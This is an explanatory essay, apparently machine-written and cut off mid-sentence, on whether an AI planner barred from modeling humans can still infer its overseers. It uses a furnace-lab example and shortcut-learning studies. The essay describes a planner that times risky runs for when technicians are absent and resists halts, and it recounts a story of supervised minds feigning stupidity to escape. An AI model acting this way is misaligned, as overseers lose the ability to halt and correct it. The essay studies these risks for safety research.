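# Whether a capable planner can infer its overseers when it is barred from modeling humans

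## What does a ban on modeling humans rule out, and how could it fail?

A ban on human modeling is a design rule for advanced AI systems. Developers who adopt it try to build a system that solves physical or mathematical problems without a *human model*, meaning a representation of human thought, preferences or behavior that would let the system predict people. Some AI safety researchers favor the rule because a system that cannot predict people should have a hard time deceiving them. Others doubt that the rule can hold. The people who run the system will stop, correct and repair it, which will change the data it learns from. A capable enough learner might infer from these changes who caused them.

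The doubt concerns *planners*, systems that choose actions by predicting their consequences and comparing the predictions against an objective. A chess program that looks ahead through possible moves is a simple case. A planner's *world model* is the part that predicts what will happen, including the effects of the planner's own actions. Programmers can write down most of a chess program's world model as the rules of the game, but a planner in a factory has to learn much of its world model from data. An *overseer* is any person or group that can halt, correct, retrain or reset the system, and an *intervention* is an overseer's act that changes what the system does or learns.

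Suppose a planner runs the furnaces of an automated materials laboratory. Its objective is the number of ceramic samples per week that reach a target density. It sets the temperatures, the gas flows and the order of the samples, and it receives only sensor logs of furnace temperature, power draw, gas pressure, room temperature and finished density. The logs contain no text, images or names. Technicians sometimes halt a furnace because it is running hotter than seems safe or because a seal needs replacing. In the log, a halt appears as a sudden fall in power draw, followed by a cold furnace and a spoiled batch. The fall in power draw is a *trace*, a pattern in the data that exists because an overseer acted.

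### The case for leaving people out

Much AI safety research relies on modeling humans. Human values are hard to write down, so researchers have systems learn them from what people say they prefer, what they approve of and how they behave. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) asked the field to put more effort into designs that work without human models. Their term covers these learned stand-ins for human values, and also models that imitate other aspects of human thought or behavior without explicitly aiming to capture preferences. They distinguished a person's actual preferences, which are what the person would want on reflection, from the procedures people use to evaluate preferences, such as approving of whatever looks good after limited thought. Human models capture these procedures, as in their example of an accurate predictor of whether people will say yes or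 no to a description of an outcome.

One of Kumar and Garrabrant's two main reasons for avoiding human models is that they make audits less reliable. Suppose a system designs a transit network for a new city, and its developers first test it in a sandbox on invented city data. The designs look good to them. If the system has learned about transit and nothing about people, this is fair evidence that the designs are good, because the system had no way to aim for designs that merely look good. If it has also learned what people approve of, the designs may look good more because of that knowledge than because of their quality. A bad design that looks good may well be easier to find than a good one, and the developers have only their own judgment to check it with. Kumar and Garrabrant explain this using mutual information, which is how much you learn about one quantity from knowing another. A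 system that models people shares more information with its auditors, so their audit is less independent. They compared it to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the material.

Kumar and Garrabrant also conceded that a ban only partly solves this problem. Developers who reject odd designs, debug the system and try again will end up favoring systems whose flaws they fail to notice, even if no version contains a model of a person. They judged this pressure weaker than the pressure inside a system that searches directly against a model of its reviewers. That seems right, though even the weaker pressure lets overseers shape a system whose data never mentions them.

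Kumar and Garrabrant's other main reason is that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." A good psychological model can predict the mistakes people are likely to make and the loopholes they are likely to overlook, which makes it easier to break through security, hide activity and mislead reviewers. If a bug leaves a system with the wrong objective and the system already models people, it can use that model against them immediately. Kumar and Garrabrant offered this as a judgment about designs and did not test it experimentally, and it cannot hold for every human model. For example, a regression that predicts which patients will miss their appointments is a human model, but no small bug would make it manipulate people. The claim is much more plausible for detailed, general models inside a capable planner.

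Garrabrant later gave "close" a more exact sense in a 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). He was thinking mainly of what an inspector could tell apart by looking inside the system. He thought that with twenty years of serious effort, inspectors might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he saw no hope of their distinguishing a system that models people to manipulate them from one that models people for a legitimate purpose. Shah agreed about the direction but was much more optimistic about inspection. His main counterargument was that feedback on how a system reasons carries information about the people who give it, so a strict ban also gives up that kind of oversight, which he thought could add a great deal of safety. He still favored steering AI toward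 physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

The best-known concrete version of the ban is STEM AI, a 2020 proposal to train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would use transparency tools, which read a network's internal computations, to check that the model considers nothing outside those problems. The hope is that the system would be powerful in those subjects but far less able to trick people than one that models them in detail.

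### Three things a ban can mean

Advocates of a ban do not all have the same restriction in mind.

A ban on human *data* limits what the system learns from. Kumar and Garrabrant's example is an AI trained in a virtual world generated by a program, which they say seems much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. The furnace planner already satisfies this ban.

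A ban on human *representations* limits what the system may contain, regardless of how the content got there. This is closest to Garrabrant's position in the 2021 conversation, where he set aside whether a system has an incentive to model people and asked "is there modeling of humans at all?" The transparency tools in STEM AI serve the same purpose. Arbital's wiki entry *Behaviorist genie* describes a related design that may model minds only through an approved class of models.

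A ban on human models in *planning* lets the system contain a human model but forbids the planner, the part that compares actions, from using it. The laboratory's world model might predict that a technician will halt the third furnace at noon, but the planner would have to choose its schedule without using that prediction.

A system can satisfy one of these bans and break another. The furnace planner's data contains no people, but its world model may still come to include them. Conversely, a system could learn algebra from proofs that people wrote without learning anything usable about those people, though it would be hard to show that it hadn't. The two reasons for a ban also support different versions of it. For an independent audit, it would be enough that no model of the reviewers influenced the design under review, so a planning ban would suffice if it worked. A planning ban is not enough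 to address the worry about manipulation, because it leaves a complete human model in the system, which a single bug could let the planner use. The data ban is useful only because it makes the other two easier to achieve.

Shah objected to treating human modeling as a yes-or-no matter and proposed a scale from 0 to 10 for how much a system models people. He argued that a system's score depends mostly on the task its developers give it and less on the source of its feedback. On that view, a furnace planner scores low and a marketing system scores high, and whoever writes the ban has to choose a cutoff.

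### Four levels of inference

A planner could "infer its overseers" in several senses, which differ greatly in difficulty and danger. The furnaces illustrate these differences.

A *halt-rate model* predicts how likely a halt is in each state, with no account of its cause. In symbols it is

$$P(\text{halt} \mid s, a),$$

where $s$ is the state that the log records and $a$ is the planner's action. Suppose the log contains 40 halts in 1,000 hours of running above 1,400 °C and 5 halts in 1,000 hours below it. The rates are 4% and 0.5% per hour, so a ten-hour hot run has a 34% chance of interruption and a cooler run about a 5% chance. Say a hot run yields ten good samples, a cooler run yields eight, and a halt spoils the batch. The planner then expects 6.6 samples from the hot run and 7.6 from the cooler one, and it chooses the cooler one. Nothing in the calculation concerns people. If the technicians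 were halting furnaces because of the heat, they have also got what they wanted.

A *hidden-cause model* adds an unobserved variable $z$ that explains when halts and other anomalies occur:

$$P(\text{halt} \mid \text{log}, a) = \sum_z P(z \mid \text{log})\, P(\text{halt} \mid s, a, z).$$

Suppose that halts come in clusters, across furnaces that share no wiring, and that the room is half a degree warmer during those hours. A hidden variable $z$ that is on in some hours and off in others accounts for both patterns. It corresponds to technicians being in the room, though the model has no such label for it. If the planner considers cooling the room, a halt-rate model that has learned only the correlation between warmth and halts predicts fewer halts, while the hidden-cause model predicts no change because $z$ causes both. The hidden-cause model also lets the planner find a better schedule by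 saving the hot runs for hours when $z$ is probably off. If no halts occur in those hours, each hot run is worth its full ten samples, and the planner will do what the technicians object to while they are away.

An *agent model* represents the hidden cause as pursuing something and adapting to what the planner does. The probability of a halt now depends on a goal $g$ that the model assigns to the cause, and on the planner's whole policy $\pi$, its way of acting across situations:

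$$P(\text{halt} \mid s, \pi, g).$$

Suppose the technicians find scorched linings in the morning and begin checking the furnaces at night. A model in which $z$ switches on and off in a fixed pattern then fails. A model in which something acts to keep the furnaces below a certain temperature predicts halts whenever the furnaces get too hot, whatever the hour. It also predicts no halt when the cause cannot detect the heat, which is a more troubling thing for a planner to work out.

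The fourth level is a *human model*, which adds human traits such as fatigue, habit, language, and trust to a model of an agent. A planner with a human model could predict that a technician near the end of a long shift will accept a plausible temperature reading, or which message would persuade that technician to leave a furnace running.

A ban on human modeling excludes the human model by definition. It probably couldn't also exclude a halt-rate model, or an on-off variable that correlates with a warmer room, without forbidding much ordinary engineering. The agent model is the disputed case. In the question period after the 2021 conversation, a participant suggested that a system that reasons about agents in general, without knowing that its overseers are human, might still attack whoever was running its sandbox. Garrabrant replied that thinking about agents in general was "already scary,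 but not as scary", and that he did not know whether a very powerful system could work without it. Shah thought that anyone who tried to exclude the reasoning behind a planned betrayal should probably exclude general reasoning about agency too.

### The argument in five steps

Parts of this worry appear in earlier work. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists limiting an AI's information as one way of "stunting" it, and *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, cautions that a strong AI may infer much from little information. In the 2021 conversation, Shah argued that a system with goals would have a use for more resources, which gives it a reason to learn about the outside world, including the people in it. He thought a STEM system somewhat smarter than humans would be fairly low-risk because it would lack knowledge about people, but he was far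 more afraid of one much smarter than that. Few texts set out the whole argument, which runs as follows.

1. Traces reach the data. Interventions change what the planner observes even after developers have removed every text, image and record of people.
2. The world model posits a hidden cause, because halts and anomalies are easier to predict with one than without.
3. The world model represents that cause as an agent, because the cause responds to what the planner does.
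4. This gives the planner reasons and means to resist. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, ceramics included, so the planner has an *instrumental reason* to avoid halts, and the agent model tells it what the overseers can detect and how they will respond.
5. No restriction on data, representation or planning blocks the chain at a bearable cost.

The claims about traces, hidden causes and agents concern learning, and experiments can provide evidence about them. The claim about reasons and means also requires the system to be a planner, since a system that only predicts doesn't choose among actions. The claim about restrictions depends on what developers are willing to give up. Kumar and Garrabrant listed serious drawbacks: a system without human models is hard to put to good use, explicit objectives tend to omit things people care about, and modeling people may be the best way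 to perform well on some tasks. In the laboratory, the technicians could most reliably keep halts out of the log by no longer halting the furnaces, but that would also end their oversight.

The steps depend on each other less than the list suggests. The furnace planner changed its schedule to avoid halts using only a model of the halt rate, so a critic who shows that planners rarely form models of agents has ruled out only the more cunning forms of resistance. The argument also never requires a model of humans. A planner could complete the first four steps without representing whether a technician or another machine was causing the halts, and its developers could truthfully report that it had complied with the ban.

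## What signs of overseers remain in data that contains no people?

The argument starts from the claim that overseers leave traces in the planner's data. They do so most obviously when they halt a furnace, but also when they repair things, tidy records and decide what to work on. The table lists eight kinds of trace and the form each might take in the furnace log.

| Trace | What the overseer does | What the furnace log might show |
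|---|---|---|
| Halt | Stops a furnace | Power draw drops and the batch fails |
| Overridden action | Replaces the planner's setting | The planner asked for 1,450 °C and the furnace ran at 1,380 °C |
| Reset | Returns the equipment to a starting state | Every furnace is suddenly cold and every gas tank full |
| Rollback | Reinstates an earlier version of the planner | Past choices that the present version would not make |
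| Filtered gap | Deletes records before training | No runs above 1,500 °C, although the furnaces can go hotter |
| Corrected label | Measures a sample again and overwrites the old figure | A density that does not fit the firing that produced it |
| Choice of tasks | Decides which materials and targets matter | The same few ceramics, with targets in round numbers |
| Equipment design | Buys, builds and configures the furnaces | One reading every 60 seconds and a fixed upper temperature |

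A halt is much easier to notice than the 60-second interval because it interrupts the log's usual pattern. The interval never changes, so a planner has nothing to compare it with and may treat it as a fact of nature.

Even an obvious interruption can be ambiguous. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, described overridden actions formally. Standard models of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, assume that whatever action the system's policy picks is the one that happens. Langlois and Everitt replaced this assumption with a function

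$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s),$$

the probability that action $a$ takes place in state $s$ when the system's policy is $\pi$. Without interference it equals $\pi(a \mid s)$, the policy's own probability of choosing $a$. Suppose the furnace planner asks for 1,450 °C on 50 occasions and gets 1,380 °C on 12 of them. It can estimate the chance of that substitution at 24%. But Langlois and Everitt's function also covers faulty actuators, physical damage and the errors that creep in when engineers compress a policy to fit small hardware. A sticking gas valve and a technician turning down a dial could produce the same 12 entries.

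A gap left by filtering is harder to see because the evidence is gone, but the remaining data can still be skewed. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied the records of 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. Patients in class 4 of the scale that anesthesiologists use for physical health had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as patients in class 1, the healthiest. Keeping only patients with plentiful records therefore produces a sicker sample, even though the rule doesn't refer to sickness. Someone who saw only that sample would need to know how sick patients usually are to notice the skew. Likewise, the furnace planner would find the lack of hot runs odd only if it had some reason to expect them.

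### What tasks and rooms carry over from people

A ban on human data usually leaves the tasks in place, and tasks can carry information about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant listed this among the difficulties for their own proposal. They wrote that even abstract work such as puzzle solving carries some information about whoever designed the puzzles, and more if the designers tuned the puzzles to encode a human problem. Suppose the laboratory also gave the planner the shapes of the dental crowns to be fired. No file would mention a person, but the shapes would come in a small number of types, many of them in mirror-image pairs, with no two crowns quite alike. A good learner could work out a fair amount about mouths from them.

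Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar view while working on a different problem. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), he asked whether giving a question-answering system little information about people could stop it from learning to predict what they would say instead of answering honestly. He thought that some leakage of this information from the environment "seems inevitable", because human artifacts show how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them. He added that moderate leakage might be fine, though it would make him quite uncomfortable. He objected more broadly to any method whose safety depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated learner.

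Rohin Shah, who later debated human modeling with Garrabrant, had already tested how much a room can disclose about its occupant. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, placed a simulated robot in small grid worlds where a simulated person, Alice, had been acting for some time. The robot saw a single state $s_0$, the world as Alice left it. For each candidate set of preferences $\theta$, it added up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led there:

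$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history} \mid \theta).$$

The robot then adopted the preferences that made the observed state most likely. In one room, an intact vase stood where a careless person would probably have knocked it over. The robot inferred that Alice cared about vases and walked around it, although its instructions mentioned only a door. In another world, the robot had no instructions. It found two apples in a basket that had started empty, inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and kept picking them. The method failed when the vase stood far from any path Alice would have taken, because an intact vase there was no evidence of her wishes.

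These results show that the information is present, but the robot had a lot of help extracting it. It knew exactly how its world worked, and its designers had given it a model of a roughly rational person. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that without that knowledge of the world, it is hard to tell whether people created some feature of the room. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) extends the approach to rewards and punishments, treating a score of +1 or −1 as a person's choice between two options. There too, the designers supply the model of the person. A planner barred from modeling humans gets the room and the scores without being told that people produced them.

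### What a halted planner can observe

The planner can learn what happened when technicians halt a furnace, because it keeps receiving readings. But it receives nothing once they halt the planner itself, so its own history can never include its permanent shutdown.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, worked out what this does to a learner. They defined an agent's death as the point after which it gets no more observations. If the agent has history $h$ and takes action $a$, its environment model $\nu$ assigns a probability to each possible next observation $e$, and the probability of death is whatever is left over:

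$$L(h,a) = 1 - \sum_e \nu(e \mid h, a).$$

If the probabilities add up to 0.99, there is a 1% chance that nothing follows. Martin and colleagues applied this definition to AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but could not run on a real computer. They proved that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero along the course it actually takes, however dangerous the environment is.

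Suppose a learner gives equal odds to two hypotheses, that each hour carries a 1% risk of permanent shutdown and that there is no risk. Its chance of surviving 100 hours is 37% under the risky hypothesis and 100% under the safe one. After surviving 100 hours, the learner therefore gives the risky hypothesis a probability of 27%, and after 500 hours less than 1%. Only a shutdown could shift the odds the other way, and the learner can't observe its own permanent shutdown. Martin and colleagues noted an exception. An agent that always avoids a certain action never gathers evidence that the action is safe, so it can go on believing that the action would kill it.

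The theorem concerns an agent with one life and no history to read except its own, so other planners may still be able to learn about their own shutdowns. Developers restart the planners they halt, and they train new versions on the logs of old ones. A new version could read 200 earlier runs, find that 30 stop in the middle of a firing, and estimate the rate of halts as easily as the rate of cracked samples. If the developers had deleted those 30 runs, the new version would, like AIXI, have only uninterrupted runs to learn from.

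Restarts leave evidence too, even if the developers strip the timestamps. Suppose a furnace reads 1,400 °C in one row of the log and 528 °C in the next. If the room is at 20 °C and the temperature difference between furnace and room shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every three hours, then about three hours passed between the two rows. Real furnaces cool less neatly, but the planner would learn how they cool from its other data. A power cut would leave the same two rows, so they don't show what caused the gap.

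A rollback removes more evidence, because the earlier version of the planner has no memory of what the later version learned. Only outside records can reveal the rollback. If the log credits the planner with a schedule it would never have chosen, either its estimate of its own behavior is wrong or something else chose the schedule.

### How much evidence twenty halts provide

One can measure the strength of a trace. Suppose the furnaces run around the clock and the log covers several months, during which technicians halt furnaces 20 times. All 20 halts fall in the same 45 hours of the 168-hour week, nine hours a day on five days, when the laboratory has staff. If halts were equally likely at any hour, each would have a 45/168 chance, or about 27%, of landing in that window. The chance that all 20 would do so is about one in 280 billion. In bits, where each bit doubles the odds in favor of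 a hypothesis, the evidence for a model that confines halts to those hours is

$$20 \times \log_2 \frac{168}{45} \approx 38 \text{ bits}.$$

That figure slightly overstates the evidence for the schedule, because the planner did not know in advance which 45 hours to consider. Suppose it searches over every schedule made of one daily block on consecutive days. With 24 starting hours, 24 lengths, 7 first days and 7 possible numbers of days, there are 28,224 of these, and singling one out takes about 15 bits. That leaves 23 bits, which is still odds of millions to one. Each halt adds 1.9 bits, so the evidence starts to favor the schedule over the constant rate at the eighth halt. The trace is strong because the schedule is simple. If the planner had instead considered every possible set of 45 hours equally likely beforehand, singling one out would take about 137 bits, and it would need far more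 than 20 halts.

The calculation also treats the 20 halts as independent. If a gas leak made the technicians stop five furnaces at once, those five halts should count as one.

The 38 bits favor a weekly schedule over a constant rate, but they do not yet show that a person is involved. A timer that cut the power during the same 45 hours would make these halts just as likely as a technician would. Telling the two apart requires looking at how the halts respond to what the planner does.

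### The ovens at the Parkes telescope

Astronomers have faced a problem similar to the planner's. The Parkes radio telescope in Australia recorded brief bursts, known as perytons, at frequencies around 1.4 GHz. Each lasted about a quarter of a second and swept across frequencies almost as a pulse from space does after passing through thin plasma. This resemblance cast doubt on the first fast radio burst, a millisecond flash that seemed to come from outside the galaxy.

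The first clue to the source of perytons was their timing. *Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope* (Petroff, Keane and colleagues, 2015) reports that the 25 perytons in the earlier literature occurred only in office hours, mostly on weekdays, though *Perytons and their Possible Sources* (2014) counts one night-time detection at Bleien in Switzerland. This pattern made people suspect a human source but didn't identify one, and *Perytons and their Possible Sources* still left open a local natural phenomenon. *What Perytons Aren't, and Might Be* (2014) mentions microwave ovens only as one speculation among several, alongside circuit breakers and fluorescent lamps. *Fast Radio Bursts* (2018), a later review, notes that other candidates included meteors and passing aircraft.

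In December 2014 the observatory installed a monitor that covered a much wider range of frequencies. Three perytons arrived in one week of January 2015, and each coincided with emission at 2.3–2.5 GHz, a band that microwave ovens use. Petroff and colleagues then ran the site's ovens, each with a mug of water inside. Their early tests were inconclusive. On 17 March they stopped the staff kitchen oven by opening its door mid-cycle, and three bright perytons appeared at exactly those moments. An oven in the visitors center produced six more in the same way. Opening the door produced a peryton about half the time.

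With the cause in hand, they could reread old data. Of the 46 perytons recorded at Parkes since 1998, 16 had occurred within seven minutes on a single day that year. Eight of the 15 intervals between them were within 0.3 seconds of 22 seconds, the period on which that model of oven switches its power on and off at reduced settings. Petroff and colleagues concluded that somebody had set the oven to less than full power and had opened the door several times. They could not reproduce this cluster, and guessed that a piece of foil had compromised the shielding. (The cluster also illustrates the point about independence, since 16 bursts from one lunch say little about the weekly timetable.)

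So a radio telescope pointed at the sky had recorded someone heating food 17 years earlier. To trace the timetable to a kitchen, the astronomers added a new instrument, experimented on the suspected cause, and used what they already knew about ovens and lunch breaks. A learner with only the original 1.4 GHz recordings could have found the office hours and the 22-second cycle, but it is much less clear that it could have gone further.

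### Hospital records and X-rays

Human traces interfered with the science at Parkes, but in hospital records they can predict survival better than the measurements do. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and 272 types of laboratory test. For each type, they predicted whether a patient would be alive about three years later, using one model based on the test's result and another based on its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the time since any earlier test). Both models also used age, sex and race. Result or timing improved the prediction for 174 types of test, and timing did better than the result in 118 of those (68%).

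Agniel and colleagues found that 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am survived, while among patients tested at 4 pm, 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count survived. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried, so the hour of a test is evidence of their worry. The study used deliberately simple models with one type of test at a time, so its figures do not show that timing would still predict survival better than test results in a model that included all the data. Its data also describes patients, which the furnace log does not. But the data contained nothing about what the doctors thought, and their judgment still improved the predictions of a model that had no representation of doctors. The technicians' judgment would improve a halt-rate model in the same way.

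An X-ray image can reveal which hospital it came from. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a neural network to identify the system an image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of test images from the National Institutes of Health and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital. A second network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department with no errors in 6,254 images. Some of the differences were easy to explain. The metal token that technicians place on the patient differs between sites, and the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which Zech and colleagues discovered only when they looked through the images by hand. But the networks did not need the token. On average, 36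 of the 49 regions of an image were each enough to identify the National Institutes of Health with at least 95% certainty.

Those networks had the hospital names as training labels, so they show only that the images contained the information. In an experiment closer to the planner's situation, Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia and varied how common it was at each hospital, keeping the overall rate at 5%. They scored each network by the chance that it would rank a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana, the third system. When 9.9% of Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the other hospital's patients had pneumonia, the score rose to 0.899 at the familiar hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.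 The obvious explanation is that the network learned to recognize the hospital because doing so helped it predict pneumonia, even though it was trained only to detect pneumonia.

Later work supports and narrows the finding. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, which used X-rays from two institutions and three device manufacturers, found that adding images from another institution did not hurt a COVID-19 classifier's performance, while adding images from another manufacturer's device cut it by up to 8%. In that data, the device mattered more than the institution. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 framework for detecting such shortcuts, cites a case in which scanner identity perfectly predicted hip-fracture labels.

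Learners also find patterns that are not traces of anything. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes how Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from knee X-rays, with moderate accuracy, which patients avoid refried beans, and it warns that such networks can find associations even in random numbers. A planner could likewise attribute a run of halts to a hidden cause when the halts came from bad luck. Some datasets also lack the marks one might expect. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that networks built to detect differences in sharpness and contrast found them in one public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but found none in three collections that medical professionals had curated. That is good evidence about sharpness and contrast, but little evidence about the metal tokens or any other mark that nobody thought to test for.

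## Can a learner work out a cause that its data leaves out?

The astronomers at Parkes traced their bursts to a kitchen because they already knew about microwave ovens and lunch breaks. The second step of the argument, that a planner's world model will include a hidden cause for halts and other anomalies, concerns learners that lack such knowledge. This step could mean only that the planner learns to track something unseen that is on in some hours and off in others, or it could mean that the planner works out what that something is. The evidence for the first reading is much better.

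### An argument that strong reasoners need little data

The best-known case for the ambitious reading is Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). It imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to change brightness, one each second. Each star becomes brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256, so the changes form a binary sequence. They stop after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 signals.

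People notice that the signals come in groups of 32 and that the groups form a grid, 512 wide and 256 high. After years of analysis, two rival theories remain. One treats the grid as a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as a cellular automaton, a simple computation on a grid of cells. Ten years later a second grid arrives. It fits small movements of the five-dimensional objects and looks nothing like what the automaton theory predicted. Physicists write down laws of motion and have to revise them heavily after the third grid. From the fifth grid on, the grids look almost exactly as they expect.

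Over the following millennia the pictures show creatures with tentacles, apparently teaching a word for "rock". People conclude from the slow pace of the lesson that the senders are not very bright, and also that their own universe is a simulation on the senders' computers. They theorize about how the senders evolved, plan how to persuade them to "let us out of the box", and pretend to be stupid in the meantime. They succeed within three of the senders' days, or half a billion years on Earth. The story illustrates the worry about overseers, with humanity as the supervised system.

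Yudkowsky concluded that human scientists use only a tiny part of the information in their data. He claimed that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepted that, on average, one more bit of data cannot eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Even so, 20 bits could in principle single out one hypothesis among a million equally likely ones. A furnace log with five 12-bit readings a minute grows by one bit per second, as fast as the message from the stars.

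Most of those bits would give the planner no new information, because a furnace at a steady 1,400 °C produces nearly the same reading every minute. Yudkowsky himself noted that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit is uninformative about anything it doesn't correlate with.

The people in the story also start out knowing mathematics, physics and cryptography, and they have spent their lives among other minds. When their evolutionary psychologists guess at the senders' character, they reason from the evolution of life on Earth. The senders want to be understood, at least once they start teaching words. A learner that had never encountered a mind, and whose overseers were not trying to communicate, would have a much harder problem, and the story gives no reason to think it would succeed.

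### What a falling apple leaves open

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, examined the apple claim in 2023. titotal took it to mean that a few frames would make Newton's theory a leading candidate and give general relativity a decent probability, while acknowledging that Yudkowsky might have meant something weaker.

titotal agreed that the first frames would teach a strong reasoner a lot. Two pictures in which the apple has turned slightly could reveal objects in three dimensions, and a third could suggest acceleration. But the returns diminish quickly. Once the reasoner is confident that the apple accelerates at a constant rate, the 21st frame adds very little to the first 20.

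The frames also fit many theories. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might exert a constant force on everything above it. Apples might have some unseen property, like electric charge, that draws them to the ground. The true explanation, that masses attract each other, requires an object outside the picture about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in it. A reasoner that prefers simple theories would therefore rank the truth below its rivals. Two apples falling side by side would even count against it, because they don't visibly move toward each other. titotal put the gravitational pull between two 0.1 kg apples half a meter apart at about 2 trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, ten billion times as much.

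More footage would not let the reasoner detect the pull between apples, because nearby apples also alter the flow of air around each other, and the reasoner doesn't know what wind is. Physicists measured the pull between masses with an apparatus that isolated it, using a 160 kg ball, a sensitive balance and a cage to keep out drafts. titotal added that the two pictures in the post were computer-generated by programs that contained neither theory of gravity. A reasoner that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they showed.

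Much of the disagreement is about what counts as coming up with a hypothesis. Yudkowsky claimed that general relativity would be somewhere on the learner's list of hypotheses, and titotal showed that the frames would not move it up the list. A hypothesis can be on a planner's list without affecting its plans. If the planner gives "something unseen is stopping the furnaces" a probability of one in a billion, it will choose the same schedule as if it had never considered the idea.

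But the planner has two advantages over the viewer of the webcam. Halts have large effects on the log, whereas the gravitational pull between apples is billions of times weaker than a breeze. The planner can also experiment, because it sets the temperatures and the order of the firings. It can therefore vary one thing while holding others fixed, which titotal argued the viewer would need to do.

### Three explanations for one log

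To see what experiments add, suppose the planner sorts 1,000 hours of its log by whether the room was warm and whether a halt occurred.

| | Halt | No halt |
|---|---|---|
| Warm room | 18 hours | 282 hours |
| Cool room | 2 hours | 698 hours |

Halts are about 20 times as common in warm hours. Warmth may trip a safety cutout, a halted furnace may release its heat into the room, or technicians may warm the room by being there and halt furnaces during their visits. Each explanation can reproduce the four counts exactly, so another 100,000 hours sorted the same way would not help choose between them. Finer timing would help a little, because a cause should come before its effect.

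Acting would help much more. Over 1,000 hours of cooling the room, the planner should see about 3 halts if warmth was tripping a cutout, and still about 20 under the other two explanations. It can then shut down a furnace itself and check whether the room warms by the usual amount. If the halts continue in the cool room and shutting down the furnace does not warm it, a hidden common cause is the best explanation left. The planner still could not tell whether that cause was a technician or a building timer that switched the heating and the power, though it may not need to know this to schedule its firings.

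Computation limits the learner as well. Yudkowsky used Solomonoff induction as his standard of comparison. This idealized method considers every hypothesis a computer could express, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and requires infinite computing power. Even at 300 bits, a very short length for a hypothesis, there are about $10^{90}$ different strings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real learners try only the explanations that their design and training can reach. A neural network might therefore miss a hidden cause that has a short description, or find one quickly because earlier training had given it many similar examples.

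### What capable agents must have learned

Arguments about ideal reasoners don't settle what an actual system would learn. Researchers at Google DeepMind instead assumed that an agent performs well and asked what it must know.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered an agent that must keep making good decisions after its world changes. A change might force a variable to a fixed value, shift it by a set amount, or make one of several such changes at random. The agent's *regret* is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible. They proved that if an agent has low regret under all such changes, someone who knows only its choices can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the world, meaning which variables cause which and with what probabilities. The model is exact when regret is zero, but when regret is small, the errors in the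 probabilities grow in proportion to it and the model may omit weak causal links.

The furnaces show how choices can reveal a cause. As before, a hot batch yields ten good samples and a cool one yields eight, but now a halt spoils only a hot batch. Halts occur only when technicians are present, and then with some probability $h$, whatever the planner is firing. Now tell the planner that technicians will be present with probability $q$. The hot batch is the better choice as long as

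$$10\,(1 - qh) > 8, \quad\text{that is,}\quad qh < 0.2.$$

If a planner that chooses well switches to cool batches at $q = 0.5$, then $h$ must be 0.4. Since we can infer how often the technicians halt a furnace from the planner's choices, its policy must contain that information. Richens and Everitt use the same kind of switching point in their proof to recover causal relations between variables that the agent never observes. They also simulated 1,000 random worlds, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, and measured how errors in the reconstructed model varied with regret.

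The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The agent must handle changes to every variable in its environment, including hidden ones. Its decision must not affect the parts of the world that its payoff depends on, which excludes a planner whose hot runs cause halts. Richens and Everitt expected that the proof could be extended to such cases. They also assumed that the agent knows which change has occurred, but this makes the result stronger, because handling unannounced changes takes at least as much knowledge. The result can fail in rare cases where the probabilities are finely tuned, and the reconstruction covers only variables that influence the payoff, directly or through other variables.

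The theorem also doesn't show that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt pointed out that an agent cannot learn the right causal model if its training data fits several models. In the warm-room example, a planner with only the four counts could not know what cooling the room would do, so it could not be relied on to cope with a cooler room.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the world fixed and varied the goals. Their agent lives in a finite world whose rules never change, sees its full state, and can get from any state to any other. It pursues goals made of up to $n$ steps, such as reaching one state and then another. On every such goal, its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best achievable. They proved that the agent's choices determine the probability $P$ of every transition in the world, to within

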